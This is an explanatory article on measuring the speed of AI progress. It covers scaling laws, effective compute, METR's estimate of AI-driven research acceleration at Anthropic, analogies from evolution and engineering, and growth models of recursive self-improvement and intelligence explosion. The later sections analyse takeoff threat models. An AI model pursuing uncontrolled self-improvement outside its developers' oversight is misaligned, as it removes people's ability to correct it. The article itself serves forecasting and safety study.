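# How fast AI capabilities can improve through design, training and selection

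## What is improving and how its speed is measured

Most systems now called artificial intelligence (AI), such as ChatGPT and Claude, are large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text, and increasingly from practice at set tasks, to answer questions, write code and do work on a computer. Developers deliberately improve them by using more computation, looking for better methods and data, and keeping whatever works. AI systems now do part of that work themselves, so researchers have come to study how fast this improvement happens.

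The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes three plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030: it could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Choosing between these requires measuring progress, which is difficult because no single quantity corresponds to "capability". Two people who both believe AI is improving "twice as fast" may mean quite different things.

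### Three levels of optimisation

A language model consists of a fixed sequence of mathematical operations and a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The most basic kind of optimisation happens within one training run. In pre-training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. In RL, the model attempts tasks, and the program adjusts the weights according to a score for the result.

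People do pick nearly everything else, and they search for better choices across model generations. Researchers vary the design, the data and the settings, train small models to see which changes help, and use those changes in the next large run. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, to learn how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. The results implied that DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was far too big for the amount of text it was trained on. For the final run, they used the same amount of computation as for Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

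AI systems now help with that search. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) is a news report on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It says that Anthropic's researchers use the models mostly as assistants, and that fully autonomous contributions are not yet the main driver of progress. A better model can help find the next improvement sooner, which creates a feedback loop. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

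### Compute, data and time to think

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each parameter, each token requires about two operations in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Experiment compute, which researchers use to try out ideas, is additional.

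The quality of training data matters as well as its quantity, since a model learns more per token from text that suits the tasks it will face. Algorithmic efficiency improves when models need less training compute to reach a fixed level of performance, as with Chinchilla.

A developer can also spend computation after training, when the model answers. In "inference-time scaling", a model generates intermediate steps before its final answer. Bengio and colleagues credit this method with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. The same weights can therefore get quite different scores depending on how much computation the user pays for. The cost of answering also affects how developers train models. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)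 explains that developers often choose to train on far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss at the end of pre-training, and N and D are parameters and tokens as before. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size. A sets how large this extra loss is, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B and b do the same for limited data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Using Chinchilla's own N and D, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94, which is about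 0.25 above E.

Because the exponents are small, each successive halving of the gap takes many times as much compute as the last. Halving the size penalty takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so halving the whole gap takes about 91 times the compute. For Chinchilla, that would reduce the gap from 0.25 to about 0.12. Halving it again would take another factor of 91, or more than 8,000 times the original compute, and would reduce the gap by only half as much.

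The best split between size and data also follows from the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives it by fixing the compute budget C, replacing D with C/6N so that the loss depends only on N, and finding the N that minimizes the loss. The best N then grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). Because a and b are close, both grow roughly as the square root of compute, and the ratio of tokens to parameters changes little. With this split, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks as C^(−ab/(a+b)), an exponent of about −0.15, so every tenfold increase in compute reduces the remaining gap by about 30%.

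The general pattern of diminishing returns is more reliable than the factor of 91. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula predicts large runs from small ones and found that its predictions got worse as the difference in compute widened. The formula is still a standard tool, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) uses it with the same five parameters.

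The formula also doesn't specify which abilities appear at which loss, because loss measures only how well a model predicts text. So E, the minimum prediction error for one body of text, doesn't set a limit on what an AI system can do, especially one that has also learned by RL or has time to think before it answers.

### Effective compute

Developers increase training compute and improve efficiency at the same time, so a single measure of both is useful. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. This is the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of some base year.

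If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year, or 225-fold over two years. Doublings are easier to work with because they can be added. A factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings and a factor of 3 is 1.6, which makes about 3.9 doublings a year, or one every three months. Under the scaling law above, a year of this growth would close only about a third of the remaining gap in loss.

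People usually call growth in the efficiency factor "algorithmic progress", but it includes gains from better data, which Epoch AI suspects account for much of it. Some of that data comes from larger models. Analysts normally leave out the compute used to train those models, so a smaller model trained on their output looks more efficient than the whole process was. A single factor is also accurate only if a new method helps equally at every scale. If the method helps large models more than small ones, the efficiency gain depends on scale, and a developer who only trains a bigger model with the same method will appear to have found a better one.

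### Rate, acceleration and ceiling

Arguments about the speed of AI progress often conflate how fast AI is improving now, whether that improvement is speeding up, and how far it can go.

In the worked example, the rate is 3.9 doublings a year. If it stays at 3.9 each year, progress is not accelerating, even though the curve on an ordinary graph keeps getting steeper. Progress would be accelerating if the rate rose to, say, 5 doublings the next year and 7 the year after. The ceiling is separate from both the rate and its acceleration. Progress could accelerate for two years and then run out of improvements to find, or keep a steady pace for decades and end up much further on. A fast measured rate is therefore weak evidence about the ceiling, and a proof that some ceiling exists is little help in predicting next year's progress unless it also shows that the ceiling is near.

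METR's investigation at Anthropic had much more evidence about acceleration than about limits to improvement. METR estimated that, as of October 2026, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at close to twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check little of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, but according to Infobae, its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work and it was not confident in the conclusion. Even a confident conclusion would have covered only one year, not how far capabilities can ultimately improve.

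### What "twice as fast" can mean

Besides effective compute, people measure progress by benchmark indexes, task length and economic results. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The speeds below are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic.

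| Measure | An ordinary pace | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 15 times a year (3.9 doublings) | 225 times a year (7.8 doublings) |
| Benchmark index | 10 points a year | 20 points a year |
| Task length | doubles every 4 months (8 times a year) | doubles every 2 months (64 times a year) |
| Economic output | grows 2% a year | grows 4% a year |

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, doubling that pace means growing 225-fold a year, because two years' growth happens in one. If only the pace of efficiency gains doubles, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, effective compute grows 45-fold a year. That is 5.5 doublings a year instead of 3.9, so overall progress is about 1.4 times as fast.

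Effective compute, index points and task length will show the same speed-up if capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Epoch AI suggests picturing capability in this relationship as the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon, and thinks the linear assumption makes less sense for scores on a single benchmark. Some writers also convert one scale into another. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, converted a jump in ECI points into 2.86 doublings of task length in two months, from about 12 hours to 87. The 87-hour figure came from this conversion, not from testing the model on tasks of that length. Direct tests are also becoming less helpful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder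 to measure.

Even a directly measured time horizon depends on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, a record at the time, but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. Someone who needed reliable work would have seen almost no progress.

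Growth measured by an index can be misleading because of the tasks the index covers or the baseline used for comparison. METR's central estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. METR also cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Anthropic's safety policy sets a stricter threshold, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Under the policy, the company compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and assesses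 whether AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, whereas the company said it "may imminently" do so.

Revenue growth is another measure of speed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in the part of 2026 for which he had data. These figures equal 1.7, 2.2 and 3.0 doublings a year, so the 2026 growth rate was about 1.8 times the 2024 rate. However, the combined rate could have risen without either OpenAI or Anthropic growing faster than before, because Anthropic had been growing about 10 times a year, compared with 3 to 4 times for OpenAI, and its share of the total was rising.

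Uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies what a person or an organisation produces, differs from all of these measures. In a poll, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with their best internal model, over the same period in which the index grew 1.9 times as fast. METR treated the poll as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person does not carry over to the whole company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test, under which uplift is fourfold if the company would be just as happy to give up AI and instead have technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached fourfold uplift.

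## Rates in natural selection, breeding and older technologies

Natural selection, animal breeding and engineering also produce improvements by trying variations and keeping the ones that work. Their records go back much further than AI's, so people have used them as evidence for both abrupt and gradual progress in AI.

### The information limit on natural selection

Biologists can measure the speed of evolution in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose half the animals in a population carry one version of a gene. If only those animals breed, all their offspring have it, and selection has produced one bit of information. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) explains that, more generally, the geneticist Motoo Kimura counted log₂(1/p) bits when a type that starts at frequency p takes over the population. This gives one bit for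 p = 1/2 and about ten for p = 1/1,000.

Rarer variants give more bits but take longer to spread. If births double the population each generation and only the fitter half survives, a variant can at most double its share each time. One that starts at 1 in 1,000 needs about ten generations to take over, and its spread supplies about ten bits. On this reasoning, such selection supplies at most about one bit per generation, much as a pass-or-fail score in reinforcement learning supplies at most one bit per attempt. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had already shown that the number of deaths needed to spread a variant doesn't depend on how strongly selection favours it. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Kimura pointed out that this number is exactly the information gained.

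*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a limit that Worden first derived in 1995. If each pair has N offspring on average, the species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits of information per generation over the long run. That is one bit with four offspring and three bits with 16. Worden counts only information that shows up in the animals' bodies or behaviour. All traits share the total, so faster improvement in the immune system leaves less for the brain.

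Most selection is much weaker than this limit allows. In Worden's example, a new sense organ takes 40 bits of new design and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of all 40 bits appearing at random in one animal is about one in a trillion, so he assumes the organ evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each adding 2% to fitness. At each stage, about one animal in 16 has the right 4 bits by chance, and with a 2% advantage these animals take about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, which is a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

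### What sexual recombination changes

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999, using a model that Worden describes and argues against. In the model, a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good sites. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, which fits Kimura's figure. If parents mix their genes, it gains roughly √G bits per generation.

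The gain is much larger because each death can remove many bad sites at once. When sites start out good or bad at random, the number of good ones varies between animals with a standard deviation of √G/2, and the fitter half, which survives, averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. For a genome of 100 million sites, the survivors therefore have about 4,000 more good sites than the average animal. Mixing their genes produces offspring that again vary in fitness, so selection can repeat the gain. Without mixing, the descendants of a few of the best animals soon take over, and further progress depends on new mutations.

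Worden objects that fitness doesn't add up in this way. Cells rely on chains of chemical reactions with an enzyme for every step, and if one enzyme fails, good versions of the others are of little use. He also argues that a count of good sites doesn't measure how much design an animal's body contains.

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a more general limit that doesn't depend on MacKay's assumption. A population gains at most k × N × C bits per generation, where N is now the population size and C measures how much fitness varies between individuals. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. If only the fitter half breeds, C equals 1, so a sexual population of 10,000 can gain at most 20,000 bits per generation. Real populations can fall far below this limit, and they come close to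 it only when selection on each gene is weak. Very strong selection on a single gene yields as little as one bit per unit of C, which Hledík and colleagues say is why Kimura and Worden arrived at such strict limits.

So the one-bit figure describes strong selection on one variant at a time and isn't a general speed limit. Many traits depend on a large number of genes with small effects, and selection on those traits can be much more efficient. Worden's objection still matters for a new organ whose parts work only together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, argued for the strict limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, then added a note that a simulation of a sexually reproducing population was failing to match it.

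### Broiler chickens from 1957 to 2005

Breeders also rely on selection, but they choose which traits to select for. Their results are unusually easy to measure in broilers, which are chickens raised for meat. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* describes a comparison of strains that breeders had left unselected since 1957, 1978 and 2005, which separates the effect of genes from that of better feed. According to *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude*, a bird of the 1957 strain weighed 0.90 kg at 56 days and one of the 2005 strain weighed 4.20 kg, about 4.7 times as much. The feed eaten per gram of weight gain fell by about a third, from 2.85 to 1.92 grams.

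The weight gain is 3.3% a year, or a doubling every 22 years. Chickens can't have gained weight at nearly that rate for long before 1957. People probably domesticated them 5,000 to 10,000 years ago, but extending the trend back just 500 years from 1957 would give a bird weighing about a tenth of a milligram.

Breeders got this speed by concentrating on growth, efficiency and breast meat. Muscles grew faster than the hearts and lungs that supply them with oxygen, which can predispose the birds to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. Hledík and colleagues note that, beyond some point, selecting harder increases the immediate response in the chosen trait but reduces the long-term response, because the population loses genetic diversity.

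There may also be little room left for faster growth. Modern fast-growing birds reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kg at 34 to 35 days, and *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that growth at the apparent biological limit would save only another 1.2 days. If that is right, extrapolating the trend from 1957 to 2005 would badly overestimate future gains.

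### The rising cost of Moore's law

Engineers don't have to wait for a generation to breed, and they can copy good ideas from anywhere. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip of a given size has doubled about every two years, roughly 11 times as fast as the chickens' weight did.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) examined how much research it took to keep chip density doubling. They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth that each researcher contributes. Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of more than 18. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier draft, puts the decline at about 6.8% a year, enough to halve research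 productivity every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern across various industries, products and firms.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, questions the assumption that steady exponential growth is normal. After 25 doublings, a chip is over 30 million times as dense, and the next doubling adds more density than all the earlier ones combined, so the need for more people isn't surprising. The commentary disputes the word "harder", not the data. Either way, the doublings stayed on schedule because the industry kept adding researchers. Growth models of AI represent this pattern with a parameter for diminishing returns.

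Other technologies have improved at quite different speeds. OpenAI gives doubling times of ten months for the efficiency of DNA sequencing and six years for solar energy, which differ by a factor of seven. Both are extremely fast next to the 1,300 generations in Worden's example, and they are good evidence that engineered search can far outpace blind selection. But the comparison doesn't indicate which of the two technologies AI should resemble.

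### Progress in algorithms

Software is a closer comparison to AI. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers programs for logic problems, chess and Go, physics simulation, factoring large numbers, mixed integer programming (which solves problems such as scheduling) and some forms of machine learning. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much progress as better hardware. Most improvements were small, so progress looked fairly smooth from year to year.

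The data were often noisy, and the six domains aren't a random sample. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that mixed integer programming, for example, came to attention because its performance had improved. The group also describes steeply diminishing gains in the percentage accuracy of machine learning in the decades before 2013. Extrapolating that trend would have given very poor forecasts for the years that followed.

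In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) took a much broader sample of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped the algorithms into families, each containing the known methods for one problem. Around half the families improved little or not at all. The others typically improved at least as fast as Moore's law, at least for problems of moderate size. For 14% of problems, the gains far exceeded those from hardware, according to VentureBeat's *Improved algorithms may be more important for AI performance than faster hardware*.

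The gain from a better algorithm often depends on the size of the problem, because the algorithm changes how quickly the work grows. To sort n items, a simple method takes about n² steps and a good one about n × log₂ n. The good method is about 100 times as fast for 1,000 items and 50,000 times as fast for a million. The same discovery can therefore be a modest advance at one size and an enormous one at another, as can an AI method whose benefit depends on scale.

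Sherry and Thompson's results also look less smooth than Grace's. MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* describes algorithms as usually improving in large but infrequent steps, while hardware improves steadily. The results probably differ because a working chess program combines many methods and small fixes, so its strength can rise gradually even if each underlying algorithm improves in jumps. Language models also combine many methods, so Grace's smoother pattern is probably the better guide to their yearly progress, though occasional large steps are still possible.

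### How often technologies jump ahead of trend

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 37 trends from the history of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record had been rising by one unit a year and an invention suddenly raised it by 150 units, the jump was worth 150 years. Ten events were clearly worth more than a century, and another five were clearly worth between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 seemed to be worth at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear to be sure.

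AI Impacts (2019) found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but warns that its cases are probably heavily skewed towards large jumps, because the researchers were trying to find technologies that had made them. The 27% share therefore can't be read as a typical technology's chance of a large jump. Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate also makes them easier to find in slow-moving technologies. At 1% growth a year, a century of progress is a factor of 2.7. At the pace of Moore's law, it is 50 doublings, or a factor of about 10¹⁵, which hardly any single invention could provide. If the effective compute behind AI grows 15-fold a year, a sudden 1,000-fold gain counts as only two and a half years of progress, so AI could make a very disruptive jump that this measure would treat as small.

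### The dispute over human evolution

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for abrupt progress in AI starts from human evolution. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, our ape-like ancestors seem to have been no more capable than chimpanzees, yet in a geologically short time humans developed language, art and science and came to dominate the world. Yudkowsky infers that fairly small changes to the design of a mind can greatly increase what it can do, so an AI system might go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly capable with few stages in between.

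Worden's calculation supports the first step of this argument. The human brain enlarged rapidly over about 2 million years, less than 1% of the time over which animal brains have evolved. Under his limit, at most a few percent of the human brain's design can be new, so he concludes that humans mostly have more of the same circuits as other primates. This conclusion is weaker if his limit is too strict, as Hledík and colleagues' result suggests.

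Even if small changes had large effects in humans, they may not in AI. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that chimpanzee evolution wasn't primarily selecting for using technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would greatly improve these abilities could remain unused for a long time. Once the abilities began to affect survival, selection favoured them and they improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, aim for usefulness from the start. They should make the easy improvements as they go, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly.

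This reply depends on developers not overlooking something simple and powerful. According to a comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, whether they are doing so is the central question, since it seems likely that simple changes did exist in the human case. The comment also suggests that evolution might have missed them because culture gave little immediate fitness advantage. People who want useful AI have more reason to look for the equivalent.

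Pre-training, however, optimises only for predicting text, so developers select for usefulness mainly when they set reinforcement learning tasks and decide which methods to carry into the next model. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for progress across several models than for what a single training run might produce.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the leap in human progress to culture, which let people pass on substantial knowledge. Before culture, animals could pass on very little of what they learned, so each generation started almost from scratch. AI developers already reuse data, code and methods from one model to the next, so a similar leap in AI would require removing some other bottleneck of similar size. Even if one exists, human evolution can't be used to estimate how fast AI would improve, because nobody knows how many months of AI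 research correspond to 2 million years of natural selection.

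## Growth models of research that feeds on itself

A better AI system can help its developers build the next one, unlike a chicken bred to be heavier. Researchers use growth models to work out when this feedback loop speeds up and when it dies away.

### From Good's argument to Bostrom's ratio

The statistician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

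That conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose the machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than the one before, but none is more than about 21% better than the original. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that there may be no explosion if ideas get harder to find or if a shortage of some other input holds the research back.

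In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned Good's claim into the question of how much extra ability an AI system gains for the ability it puts into improving itself. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, in which k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Yudkowsky called the matching outcomes for AI "fizzle" (k below 1), "combustion" (slightly above 1) and "explosion" (well above 1).

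The reactor also shows why k alone doesn't determine the speed. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products, and the reaction would have died away without them. If immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky doesn't offer the reactor as evidence about AI, but delays matter in AI too, because a discovery can't speed up later research until someone has built it into a working system.

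Yudkowsky also gave an example from computer chips. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers, and the researchers then start running on the computers they are improving. The doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't treat this as a forecast, but he argues that Moore's law reflects how much work engineers do, so faster engineers should improve chips faster than the old trend, unless chips become much harder to improve just as AI takes over the work.

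In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power (the skilled effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). The ratio helps sort arguments, but it can't predict growth until someone measures both terms. If the rate of progress doubles, the effort may have doubled or the difficulty may have halved, and any record of past progress fits countless combinations of the two. A forecast also requires knowing how each term changes as the system improves, because a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself" (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026).

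### The growth equation

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) begins with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made AI software twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

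Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. So doublings get faster if each requires less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slower if each requires more.

The general model adapts an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

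g = c R^λ A^(−β)

- A is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of hardware can do.
- g is the growth rate of A, as a proportion of its current level.
- R is research input, such as the number of researchers at work.
- λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast.
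- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers produce half the growth rate once A has doubled.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

R^λ corresponds to Bostrom's optimisation power and A^β to his recalcitrance, but now each has a definite form. To close the loop, modellers assume that AI does all the research, that the stock of hardware stays fixed, and that more efficient software means more copies of the same AI researcher. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

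g = C A^(λ−β)

where C combines c with the number of copies at the start. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows down.

The constant C doesn't affect r, so a one-off increase in chips or effort makes every doubling quicker but can't turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a "reproduction number", which compares how strongly an improvement boosts later research with how much harder further progress has become. This number equals r if every gain carries over to later research. Burtsev points out that progress can be fast without amplifying itself, and that a loop can cross the threshold before anyone sees a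 speed-up. The near-doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is therefore compatible with r above or below 1.

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while the number of researchers rose, the extra researchers must have offset the growing difficulty. λ times the growth rate of R then equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of A divided by that of R. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and research input doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5. In steady growth, total research to date grows as fast as current research input, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

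*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of such methods, calls this simple division "naive" and says it is suitable only for rough estimates. Eth and Davidson's guess for AI software with fixed hardware, about 0.5 to 2, spans the threshold.

### Doubling times on either side of the threshold

If λ is 1, then β is 1/r, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. At r = 1.2 the factor is 0.89, so the next doublings take about 2.7, 2.4 and 2.1 months. The times form a geometric series that sums to 3/(1 − 0.891), or about 27.5 months, by which point infinitely many doublings would have occurred. At r = 0.8 the factor is 1.19, so the next doublings take about 3.6, 4.2 and 5.0 months.

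| r | Second doubling takes | Efficiency after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 months | 3.6 times | 10 times | 40 times |
| 1.0 | 3.0 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 1.2 | 2.7 months | 4.4 times | 31 times | about 240,000 times |

With today's measures of progress, the three cases would be hard to tell apart after six months, but they differ vastly after two years. A modest error in r therefore makes a forecast of several years useless, even though it barely affects a forecast of a few months.

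A fizzle can still be quick at first. Eth and Davidson consider r = 0.7 with a first doubling time of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. They compare this very roughly to the pace at which hardware and software together were already increasing the capacity of leading AI systems. The systems would by then be able to do all AI research, so another year at that pace could matter a great deal.

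In this formula, each doubling takes half as long as the last only if β = 0, so Yudkowsky's chip example assumes that chips never get harder to improve, but Bloom and colleagues found that they do. Correcting for this makes surprisingly little difference. Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 5 for AI chips, which would make each doubling take 0.57 times as long as the last and move the infinite point from 36 months to about 42. The example's larger omission is probably the time needed to build factories and manufacture the chips.

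### Why efficiency never becomes infinite

The infinity comes from using the formula where it can't apply. At r = 1.2, the 30th doubling would take about three days and the 60th a little over two hours. By the end of the 60th, efficiency would have to be about 10¹⁸ times its starting level, and researchers would have to find, test and introduce the last twofold improvement in those two hours.

Burtsev's model includes the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. However fast the researchers work, a small extra gain in capability can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. If that number is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the extra gain needs about 23 months to double. To go faster, developers must shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback. Eth and Davidson think developers could shorten the cycle. For example, if training became 30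 times as efficient, developers could train in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger system.

A ceiling on software efficiency ends the acceleration even without any delay. On fixed hardware there must be some maximum efficiency, and as A approaches it, improvements get harder to find and r falls towards zero. Acceleration stops when r drops below 1, before A reaches the ceiling.

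Burtsev's reference curve shows how much this can matter. If λ is 1 and every gain feeds back into research, r on this curve equals half the natural logarithm of the improvement still available. When r is 1.2, only an 11-fold improvement remains, and growth stops accelerating after a 1.5-fold improvement. When r is 3, a 400-fold improvement remains, and growth accelerates until a 55-fold improvement has been made. These figures are only an illustration, since Burtsev chose the curve partly to keep the mathematics simple, but they show that a value slightly above 1 may lead to a very short acceleration if r is already falling.

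Nobody knows where the real ceiling is. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect it just above the first systems that can do all AI research. Humans were the first animals clever enough to do science, but that doesn't make them the cleverest possible. Developers will also probably train those first systems with far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood, so there should be room for more efficient learning. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* draws on interviews about how far efficiency could rise beyond the level of the brain. The modeller has since conceded that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range in his simulation.

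### Where the other assumptions are weak

The equation treats r as constant over many doublings. Eth and Davidson defend this assumption mainly with evidence from other fields. For transistors and solar panels, costs fell by a consistent percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, over several decades. In the economy as a whole, research effort and income per person both grew exponentially, with income growing more slowly. But Eth and Davidson describe most of their evidence as speculative or indirect, and they consider the formula one of the more likely sources of an error that would overturn their analysis. Most past estimates of r also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, and r could be lower if hardware stopped growing.

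AI may also be good at improving only part of the software. Cunningham and colleagues describe a process with two necessary steps, each of which uses compute. Suppose the steps use equal amounts, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other. The whole process becomes only 1.98 times as efficient, and further work on the first step can't raise that above 2. Low-level code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can also become at most twice as efficient. Progress would then come in "growth spurts" that stall until AI learns to improve the remaining part. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than in the design of new architectures.

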